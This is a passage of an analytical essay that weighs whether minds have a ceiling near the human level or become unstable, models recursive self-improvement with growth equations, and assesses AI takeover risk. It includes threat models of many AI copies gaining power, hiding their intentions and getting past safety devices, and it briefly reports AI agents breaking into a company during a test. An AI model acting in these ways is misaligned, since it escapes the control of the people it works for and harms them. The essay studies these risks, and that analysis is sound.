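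The answers to each question can be summarised as an effective number of positions, which is 1 if they are all compatible and 2 if they split evenly between two views. This number averaged about 1.06 across the 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All 20 answers were compatible on 71 to 94 per cent of the questions, depending on the model.

Models given further training on narrow, odd material were much less consistent. One that had learned to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions and described itself in five incompatible ways when asked who it was. The extra training caused this incoherence without making the model more intelligent, and its score on a test of school mathematics fell by 16 percentage points. For two models trained on other narrow material, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary material restored the original consistency.

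Graham and colleagues don't claim to have proved that leading models are coherent. Most of their questions have answers that developers train models to give, so a model that answers them consistently could still be erratic elsewhere.

Coherence can also be tested by checking whether a model's preferences are consistent. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking of the three. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 possible states of the world, repeatedly asking which of two they preferred. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three options would form such a loop, since two of the eight possible patterns are loops. Loops were rarer in more capable models, and made up less than 1 per cent of sets in the largest.

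Mazeika and colleagues also tried to describe each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every option a numerical value. They allowed for noise by making each value a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The chance that the model prefers x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If x has a mean of 1, y has a mean of 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. These functions described the choices better as models grew larger.

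This is the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts, but forced choices may exaggerate the strength of a model's preferences. Graham and colleagues mention a study by Khan and others in which GPT-4o chose the neutral option in every comparison that offered one. A model could also rank options consistently because of superficial associations in its training data, without those rankings guiding what it does.

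Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, set a harder test. If someone prefers A to B, they should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi and colleagues took 100 of the statements from Mazeika's study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model passed a comparison if it chose each version at least as often as any less attractive one.

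On average, the 16 model set-ups passed 59.5 per cent of the comparisons, though they picked the better version about 97 per cent of the time when they saw both. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family show how size and reasoning affected the pass rate.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

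The largest model did worse than the middle one, which a defender of the hot mess theory could cite, but the smallest did worst. Reasoning helped at every size in this family, although it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

In this test, a single small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but a model that ignores the differences between versions and always picks the same side passes. That leniency may have helped the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which passed 80.1 per cent of the comparisons. Its choices changed little from one version to the next, and a statistical test found a clear upward trend in only 58 per cent of the comparisons.

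So Mazeika and colleagues' view that scale makes a model's preferences coherent is doubtful. But neither study shows coherence falling steadily as models become more capable.

### Long tasks

Long tasks come closer to what the instability claim is about, because a mind that undermines itself would have trouble seeing a plan through. The earlier example of a thousand-step project showed how much a small gain in reliability at each step can matter, and Hägele and colleagues cite work by Sinha and others that found the same in language models. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

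n = ln 2 / (−ln p)

If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, so cutting the rate of mistakes to a tenth makes the task about ten times as long. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can complete even longer tasks.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures something similar. It estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a roughly sixtyfold increase in under two and a half years. A later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which hardly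 affects the trend.

In 2026 an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so nobody can yet tell from this test whether the trend continues, slows or reverses beyond that point. A horizon also doesn't measure how a model fails. By definition, a model succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, so its results on those tasks are as erratic as they can be. As models improve, the tasks with the most erratic results get longer.

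AI systems do sometimes behave incoherently on long tasks. *Vending-Bench*, a 2025 study by Backlund and Petersson, had language models run a simulated vending-machine business. The better models usually made a profit, but every model had some runs that went wrong. Models forgot orders or misread delivery schedules, and some then went off on bizarre tangents and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with when a model's working memory filled up. They are good evidence that an AI system can be competent at each part of a job and still fail at the whole. But the models were well below human level at running a business, so high intelligence can't have caused the breakdowns.

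### From these trends to minds far above us

A defender of the instability claim might say that trends in AI have often continued over a very wide range of model sizes, so the trend in error incoherence may continue too. Suppose it does, and that squared bias is inversely proportional to model size while variance is inversely proportional to its square root. If we make the older model in the first table 10,000 times larger, squared bias falls from 0.16 to 0.000016 and variance from 0.04 to 0.0004. Error incoherence rises from 0.2 to 0.96, but total error falls to about a five-hundredth of what it was. The larger model would hardly ever make mistakes, and nearly all of the few it made would be random.

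A mind would break down only if the trend reversed, and the coming reversal may not be visible in earlier data. Results at or below the human level therefore give little reason to believe the instability claim. The tests stop near the human level because most of them rely on questions whose answers people already know.

Some evidence comes from systems above human level, though only in narrow fields. Chess programs have been far stronger than the best humans for years and have not become erratic as they improved. A defender can fairly reply that a chess program has one simple goal and never has to balance it against others.

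Better evidence would come from long, varied tasks that weaker models already complete reliably. Researchers could give these tasks to a series of increasingly capable models, including some that exceed the best humans in many fields, and count how often each fails at something its predecessors could do. A rise in such failures would support the instability claim if it appeared in several unrelated designs and grew with capability. It would also have to persist when models had good memory, checked their work and compared several plans before acting, because otherwise it would only be a fault that engineers could fix. The nearest existing measure is the lapse rate that Graham and colleagues calculated on multiple-choice questions, and it falls as models get larger.

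## Whether self-improvement would carry AI up to a limit

Even if stable minds far above the human range are possible, AI might never reach that level by improving itself, or might take centuries to do so. A limit just above the human level would rule out a foom, because AI would have little room to improve. But a very high limit wouldn't be enough to cause one, because the speed of self-improvement depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next.

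### The growth equation

Economists and AI researchers often describe this feedback with a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, k sets the overall pace, and r determines how strongly present capability affects further progress. Doubling A multiplies the rate of progress by 2^r. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), describes what happens for different values of r.

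- If r is below 1, each doubling of capability takes longer than the one before.
- If r equals 1, every doubling takes the same time. This is exponential growth.
- If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical line, which mathematicians call a vertical asymptote.

The table compares systems that start at the same level and the same pace (k = 1 per year).

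| r | Years to 10 times the starting level | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 1 million times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 999 | 999,999 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.94 | 1.998 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. The equation could still accurately describe growth over a very large range before something stops that growth.

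To see what determines r, we need a model of research. A common one comes from the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1 and is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is higher when ideas get harder to find as knowledge advances. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so growth slows.

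If AI systems do the research, better AI also means more labour. Ord follows recent work that takes A to be the efficiency of AI systems and sets L = CA, where C is the available computing power. Substituting this for L adds λ to the exponent on A, so

r = 1 + λ − β

With C constant, r is above 1 if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7, r is 1.2 when β is 0.5 but only 0.7 when β is 1. As Ord points out, this is a model of a labour explosion, because in it AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but not cleverer. Someone who thinks that no mind can think much better than ours could therefore accept this model.

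### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect self-improving AI to go through a long period of accelerating growth and end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence, and he doesn't claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. He is therefore a growth sceptic, and his argument supports neither the near-maximum claim nor the instability claim.

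Thorstad first argues that growth that fast, for that long, would be extraordinary, so the claim needs very strong evidence. He thinks Bostrom's evidence falls short. In Bostrom's model, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and the difficulty stays constant, r is 1 and growth is exponential. Bostrom gets r = 2 by assuming that the difficulty falls as intelligence rises, and he supports this by supposing that AI has been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, because the chip industry had to increase its research effort about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014 to keep up its pace of improvement. He seems right, which leaves little support for r = 2.

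Thorstad also uses the chip figures to argue that ideas get harder to find. Drug research shows the same pattern. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. But research models already include this effect as β. Chips kept improving because research effort grew fast enough to make up for falling productivity, and AI might supply that extra effort. Thorstad answers that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many cycles of self-improvement. That is true, but the gain in labour also compounds, so the result depends on whether λ or β is larger.

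Another of his reasons is that one slow step can hold up a whole process. If AI makes nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and can't speed up the rest, the work goes only ten times faster. This is a strong objection to growth towards infinity. But Ord notes that AI progress at ten times the human-only pace would bring a decade of advances each year, which could be dangerous even if it never sped up further.

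Thorstad adds that growth uses up resources and is constrained by physical laws. The best transistors are already about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. These obstacles could slow AI long before it reached the limits on computing discussed earlier, but they don't show where growth would stop.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in results such as chess ratings and weather forecasts. Ord, who doesn't mention Thorstad, points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress at chess is linear in rating points and exponential in a player's odds against a fixed opponent. Thorstad can fairly ask which scale, if either, tracks the ability to design better AI. But nobody has a good answer, and without one the chess results don't show that intelligence grows slowly.

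### Growth faster than exponential without an asymptote

Under the equation dA/dt = kA^r, if capability (A) grows faster than exponentially, it becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result follows from the form of the equation. If the rate of progress is A × log A instead, capability grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. Starting from 10, it would reach 100, then 10,000, then 100 million, at equal intervals. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of its number of colleagues.

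A more important reason to doubt the asymptote is that AI improves in steps. Developers, or AI systems working for them, have to design, train and test a successor before it can start work on the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of capability. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, as in the earlier example of doublings that take two years, one year, six months and so on. Ord proves that this condition is also sufficient, provided that the gains themselves add up without limit.

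Suppose that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, that the first takes 12 months to develop, and that each later one takes half as long as the one before. The times add up to 24 months, at which point capability would be infinite. If no generation can take less than a month, the first four take 22.5 months and raise capability sixteenfold. After that, capability doubles every month, or grows 4,096-fold in a year, but never becomes infinite.

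Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a fixed model in seconds, but the gains from doing so would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades. He expects growth to speed up while AI shortens these times, settle into a fast exponential once they can't get much shorter, and finally level off.

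*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) finds a related limit. It defines a reproduction number, R, as the strength of the feedback from better AI to research productivity, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. When R is above 1, the effect of an extra improvement grows from one development cycle to the next. If a cycle lasts τ years, that effect can't grow faster than (ln R)/τ per year, however much other research capacity a company adds. With R = 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect can at most double every six months.

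### Which limit would stop the rise

Growth might level off for several reasons, most of which have little to do with the maximum possible for any mind. Ord lists six kinds of limit. The table shows each one, along with what could still surpass a system that had reached it.

| What runs out | What could still do better |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resource | A mind with more matter and energy |
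| The type of hardware, such as silicon chips | A mind on another kind of hardware |
| The type of algorithm, such as neural networks | A mind with another kind of algorithm |
| Training data | A similar system with better data |
| The potential of the AI that began the process | A process that began with a different AI |

The near-maximum claim is that the limit of intelligence itself lies close to the human level. A limit on intelligence per unit of resource would support this claim only if extra resources added almost nothing, or if larger minds were physically impossible. If AI levelled off because one type of hardware, algorithm or training data had reached its limit, another approach might still go further, as in Chalmers's example of shrinking gains.

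The instability claim corresponds most closely to Ord's remark that a system might strain under its own size or complexity and stop improving before it was anywhere near optimal. But such a system, like the very large mind described earlier, could stop growing without breaking down. So could a cautious AI held up by the Löbian obstacle.

Self-improvement could also slow down well below the limit of whatever approach it uses. In Burtsev's model, progress gets harder as AI nears that limit. Suppose capability x is 0 today and 1 at the limit, the difficulty term is 2/(1 − x), and the feedback has a constant strength of 5. R then starts at 2.5 and falls to 1, where self-amplification ends, when x reaches 0.6. Burtsev places superintelligence at 0.8 for illustration, so in this invented case the self-amplifying phase would end before AI reached superintelligence. Progress would continue more slowly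 unless a new approach moved the limit.

People might also stop the process, which would be one of Chalmers's defeaters. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily.

### Why early growth is poor evidence about a distant ceiling

It would be useful if we could find a ceiling by watching for growth to slow. The simplest model of growth with a ceiling is the logistic equation:

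dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. When A is far below K, the factor in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A approaches K, the factor falls towards zero, and growth slows towards zero with it.

If today's capability is 1 and the ceiling is 10, the factor is 0.9, so the ceiling already slows growth by 10 per cent. If the ceiling is a million, it slows growth by only 0.0001 per cent. The next table shows systems whose capability would double every year without a ceiling.

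| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10 | Ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 9.9 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 | 511,856 |

After ten years, the system with the higher ceiling is a thousand times more capable than it was at the start, and only 0.1 per cent less capable than a system with no ceiling.

Real measurements are much too rough to detect a difference that small, and they could miss even a 10 per cent slowdown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of annual progress in AI algorithms that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold.

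The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because its curves have not flattened so far. In the logistic model, this is evidence only against a nearby ceiling. If the maximum for all minds were 10 per cent above the human level, growth should fall to about an eleventh of its unhindered rate by the time AI matched humans. Anyone who defends the near-maximum claim therefore has to explain why we don't see a marked slowdown in fields where AI has caught up with people. But steady growth up to or some way past the human level is compatible with a ceiling at a hundred times that level or a billion times.

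Thorstad gives an example of how badly such projections can fail. World population grew so quickly for much of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Measuring r has the same weakness. Ord shows that returns over a finite range can't confirm or rule out growth towards an asymptote, because slow growth can give way to much faster growth later. He still counts a measured value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as some evidence against it.

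### How much AI now speeds up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether AI progress already feeds on itself. They define self-sustaining acceleration as acceleration that would continue even if the number of researchers, the supply of computing power and other outside inputs stopped growing. This amounts to asking whether r is currently above 1. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and multiply three quantities:

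1. The return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They estimate that both have been tripling each year, which gives a value of 1.
2. The proportional increase in effective research effort from one extra index point. This is the quantity they know least about.
3. The number of index points gained when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times more efficient. They estimate 6.5.

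Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1, so an extra point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than that.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase starting from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by roughly 9 per cent, well below the threshold.

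Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure, the staff's own assessment, is very probably too high. Labour is also only one input to research, so making engineers four times as productive would raise research output less than fourfold. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9 per cent. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the benefit per point has probably been rising.

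The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold each year, the highest estimate they cite, and research effort only triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. That lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. This doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, because research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. But the conclusion that it hasn't begun depends on uncertain numbers.

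AI could also improve quickly without improving at everything. The feedback loop only requires AI to get better at improving AI, which involves many tasks whose results are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow ability could improve rapidly while broader abilities lag behind, for instance because good training data for them are scarce. Such a system would not be a superintelligence unless its gains spread to virtually all domains. Some kinds of improvement may also soon reach a limit. If software already runs at half its greatest possible efficiency, AI can only double its speed.

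Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. The company compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, however, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the extra code has become the bottleneck, much as one would expect from Thorstad's argument.

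OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. This shows that the company finds the models useful, but not how much they speed up its research. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can complete well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that the company's headline figure of 3.1 workdays reflects how much work OpenAI hands to AI agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

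OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Even full automation would not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because ideas could become harder to find faster than AI labour grew, or there could be too little computing power for experiments. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET research centre, concludes that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out. It also says that evidence about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to publish. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial in which a company gives a more capable model to a randomly chosen group of its researchers and compares their output with that of the others. This would measure the quantity they know least about, but they cite no company that has published such a trial.

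## What each claim would change about AI risk

The level of ability that matters most for AI risk is the takeover-capable level, at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. That level might be well below superintelligence. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI need not be superintelligent, or even general or human-level, to threaten humanity's survival. Carlsmith likewise worries about any systems that can plan, understand how power would help them carry out their plans, and outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Outperforming the best humans takes only a modest lead, which the near-maximum claim allows. METR's report on the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, is evidence that AI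 can do serious harm without being superintelligent.

### If humans are already near the maximum

If the near-maximum claim is true, no AI will ever outthink us by as much as we outthink other animals, and a sudden takeover by one brilliant system becomes much less likely.

Some growth sceptics say a lone system would need such a large lead because, to defeat everyone else, it would have to develop a decisive technology that nobody else had, such as advanced nanotechnology. Each new technology depends on a chain of earlier tools, and every step takes a lot of trial and error. The system would have to build the whole chain faster than the rest of civilisation could, as if one person in 1950 had tried to invent today's microprocessors alone. An AI only moderately smarter than the best human couldn't do this.

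This seems right about a system that works in isolation, but it doesn't apply to an AI that buys or steals the tools it needs, or to a very large number of AI systems. Some of the same sceptics expect ordinary AI to automate so much work that people lose their positions of power before any foom could happen.

Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that human power comes mostly from society and only a little from individual intelligence. She imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, and Bob, an average modern American who can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob has more power because he inherits other people's discoveries and can coordinate with far more people. Grace also mentions the Manhattan Project, which took a hundred thousand people several years even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann,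 so we shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann to produce new superweapons by itself.

Grace uses this to argue that a few superhuman systems probably wouldn't take over quickly. But her point also makes the near-maximum claim less reassuring. If power depends mainly on how many minds there are, what they know and how well they work together, a ceiling on each mind's intelligence does little to limit what a large group can do. Grace guesses that AI systems will easily outdo people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating.

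Suppose a company runs such a group, made up of a million copies of an AI that is as good as a competent engineer and thinks ten times as fast. (These numbers are invented.) Each copy works 168 hours a week instead of 40, so it does the work of 42 engineers, and together the copies do the work of 42 million. If the Manhattan Project took 300,000 person-years, they could match that labour in under three days. They couldn't build the factories or finish the experiments in that time, and large teams waste some of their effort, but no human organisation has ever had so much skilled labour.

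A tenfold speed-up is modest beside the gap between computer hardware and neurons described earlier, though fast parts don't guarantee fast thought.

Whether the copies could turn their labour into power is less clear, and Grace gives several reasons to think it would be difficult:

- AI systems may have no right to own property, vote or hold office, and the money they earn may go to their owners.
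- People will hesitate to give important jobs to systems whose goals they can't check.
- The systems would have to compete with people who use AI tools of their own, which is harder than competing with unaided people.
- Only some of the AI labour would be directed at the systems' own goals, and even less at gaining power.

Grace also observes that we could make much the same argument about corporations. They have abilities no individual has, they seek power, and their goals differ from ours, yet people mostly keep them under control. One difference is that a corporation consists of people, who can refuse to take part in something terrible. Copies of an AI are likely to have the same faults, so if one has goals that conflict with its owner's, the others probably do too.

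These obstacles make a slow loss of control more likely than a sudden one, which would give people more time to respond. But most of the obstacles depend on what people choose to allow. A government that puts human-level AI in charge of its weapons, or a business that lets AI manage its money, has removed some of them itself.

The near-maximum claim changes even less about harm that people intend. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies the ways AI might lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. Humanity has to avoid all five to survive. A ceiling near the human level would mainly reduce the danger from AI that itself intends to kill. A dictator who wants to replace soldiers and police with obedient machines doesn't need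 those machines to be exceptionally intelligent. Someone who wants to kill a lot of people may lack only skills that experts already have, and a human-level AI could supply them.

### If very high intelligence breaks down

The instability claim is less reassuring than it sounds because the breakdown has to come early enough. The table shows the main possibilities.

| Where the breakdown begins | What it does | What follows |
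|---|---|---|
| Below the takeover-capable level on every route | The system stops working and does no damage | No AI can take over |
| Below the takeover-capable level on every route | The system fails while it controls something important | No takeover, but accidents that could be catastrophic |
| Below that level for single systems but not for groups | Either | A group of stable systems could still take over |
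| Above the takeover-capable level | Either | A system could take over before it broke down |

The last row looks more likely than the first. The instability claim is, by definition, that minds break down far above the human range, while large numbers of roughly human-level systems might be enough to take over. A sceptic who thinks minds break down at a hundred times human ability must also argue that a takeover requires more than that. None of the mechanisms discussed earlier, such as wireheading or the difficulty of coordinating a very large mind, gives a reason to expect AI systems to break down before they are able to take over.

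The speed of the breakdown matters too. If a system works well at the takeover-capable level for a month before it falls apart, it may be able to take over in that time. People wouldn't necessarily regain what they had lost when it later collapsed. The collapse could make things worse if by then they depended on the system for food and electricity.

A limit that stops one kind of superintelligence may fail to stop another. Suppose that, on an invented scale, the best human scores 1, a single system needs a score of 5 to take over, and minds become unstable at 4. No single system could take over, but a hundred thousand stable systems that each scored 3 might do so together. Now suppose a sceptic is 80 per cent confident that breakdown would come in time to prevent a takeover on each of three routes: a very fast mind, a group of minds and a mind of higher quality. If the three outcomes are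 independent, the chance that breakdown would come in time on every route is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The chance would be higher if one mechanism affected all three routes, but it couldn't be above 80 per cent.

Even a breakdown that comes in time could do a lot of damage. Suppose an AI that runs a continent's power supply makes a million decisions a day, and one in a billion causes a disaster. The AI will cause a disaster about every 1,000 days, even though it has no goal that conflicts with ours. Hägele and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they compared future AI failures to industrial accidents. An erratic system would probably threaten humanity as a whole only if it had a much more dangerous job, such as controlling nuclear weapons.

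A defender of the instability claim can fairly say that some dangers require coherence. To take over, a system would probably have to hide its intentions and follow a plan for a long time, and an erratic system would likely give itself away. Grace describes "weak pseudo-agents", which tend to bring about some result but don't look for new ways to do it or try to become more consistent. A house-tidying robot that runs on a huge set of if-then rules might work reliably and never have any reason to seek power. Grace thinks customers may often prefer such systems, because a system that pursues its goal by every available means is likely to have unwelcome side effects.

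If AI stays like this, we should worry less about takeover. But these systems are stable and useful, so they don't show that high intelligence becomes unstable, and their safety doesn't depend on that claim. The studies of error incoherence described earlier also don't show that AI is becoming too erratic to carry out long plans.

Developers would also react if their newest model became unstable, by going back to the last version that worked and trying to fix the fault. The models in use would therefore tend to be about as capable as a system can be while remaining stable. A company could then run millions of copies of such a model.

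Whether those copies could take over would depend partly on the world around them. People lower the takeover-capable level when they let AI run more weapons, factories and communications, and they raise it when they improve their defences. A model too weak to take over in 2030 might be able to do so in 2040 without becoming more intelligent.

### The "technical plateau"

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, approach AI risk by asking how humanity might survive. They start with an argument that has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If we survive, at least one premise must be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

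- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy us.
- **Oversight:** some AI systems do have such goals, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

"Extremely powerful" means capable of destroying humanity over the next few thousand years. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and the loss of our ability to make meaningful choices about our lives.

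At first glance, both the near-maximum claim and the instability claim seem to lead to a technical plateau. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that it is tempting to support a technical plateau by saying that superintelligence is impossible or incoherent. They raise three objections to the idea of a plateau:

1. Self-improvement could take AI from roughly the human level to superintelligence.
2. AI might not need to be superintelligent to destroy us. Millions of human-level systems could control much of the economy and many weapons, and competition between them and humans could end in our destruction. Cappelen and colleagues call this route "supernumerosity".
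3. Human-level AI is probably on its way, because models have improved predictably with more computing power and have gained new abilities as they grew.

They consider the reply that larger language models won't learn to plan, or that training data will run out. They answer that these problems may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few thousand years.

Someone who accepts the near-maximum claim can dismiss the objection about self-improvement, because self-improvement can't take AI past a limit on all possible minds. The objection about numbers is much harder to answer, because it is compatible with that limit. To get from the near-maximum claim to a technical plateau, a sceptic must also claim that human-level AI couldn't destroy humanity, however many systems there were and however fast they ran.

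The standard for a plateau is also strict. In a reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that it would not count as a technical plateau if fairly weak AI systems drove humanity to extinction over hundreds of years. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* lists a ceiling "around where humans are" among the positions meant to refute worries about AI risk on their own. It also notes that people can combine weaker positions, such as expecting a ceiling fairly close to the human level and doubting that AI could take over. This combination is more convincing than the ceiling alone.

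A ceiling would still make some of the other ways to survive more likely. One objection that Cappelen and colleagues raise to oversight is that AI keeps gaining abilities that existing safety methods can't handle. Another is that developers will use any improvement in safety to build something more powerful. If AI could not get much more intelligent than we are, safety methods would have a better chance of catching up.

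Small risks would still accumulate. A one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year adds up to a 26 per cent chance over 3,000 years. Keeping the total below 5 per cent over the same period would require a yearly risk of less than about one in 58,000.

A ceiling might also help to keep the peace. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humans could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves, because deterrence only works between sides of roughly comparable power. The philosopher Leonard Dung, one of their critics, suggests that aligned AI systems might restrain unaligned ones. This would work better if no system could get far ahead. Cappelen and colleagues accept such a balance as a fifth way to survive, but warn that the systems might fight instead of bargaining, or that the aligned systems might be weaker than the rest.

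Instability could also help humanity survive by frightening people into a ban on further AI research. Cappelen and colleagues think that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if AI clearly caused it and a small change to the system wouldn't have prevented it. Accidents caused by a real limit on stable intelligence would meet both conditions, but developers would be tempted to treat each one as an ordinary fault. Preventing accidents could also make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the device and destroys humanity. They suggest that people should be ready to act on accidents that happen, not that anyone should cause them.

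### From survival stories to a probability

Cappelen and colleagues treat the four ways to survive as layers of protection, and AI destroys humanity only if every layer fails. They estimate the chance that each layer works if the earlier ones have failed. If these chances are a, b, c and d, then

P(humanity is destroyed) = (1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

They illustrate this with five imaginary people.

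| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Fan of alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Fan of a cultural plateau | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each layer make strong optimism unreasonable, and that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent. Even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance leaves a 20 per cent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, they must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight would then succeed.

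Dung objects that the list may leave out other ways to survive, which would make the result an upper bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that the result is much too high. The result also depends on the numbers people put in, and nobody has a reliable way to choose them.

A technical plateau can be less likely than the near-maximum claim, because AI with a ceiling near the human level might still become able to destroy us. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of the claim but sees only a one in three chance that such a ceiling would prevent this. If nothing else could produce a plateau, its chance is 0.9 × 1/3, or 30 per cent. With the moderate optimist's figures for the other layers, the risk is then 0.7 × 0.5³, or 8.75 per cent. That is seven times the risk if the plateau itself had a 90 per cent chance, which would be 0.1 × 0.5³, or 1.25 per cent.

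### How much the two claims should lower an estimate

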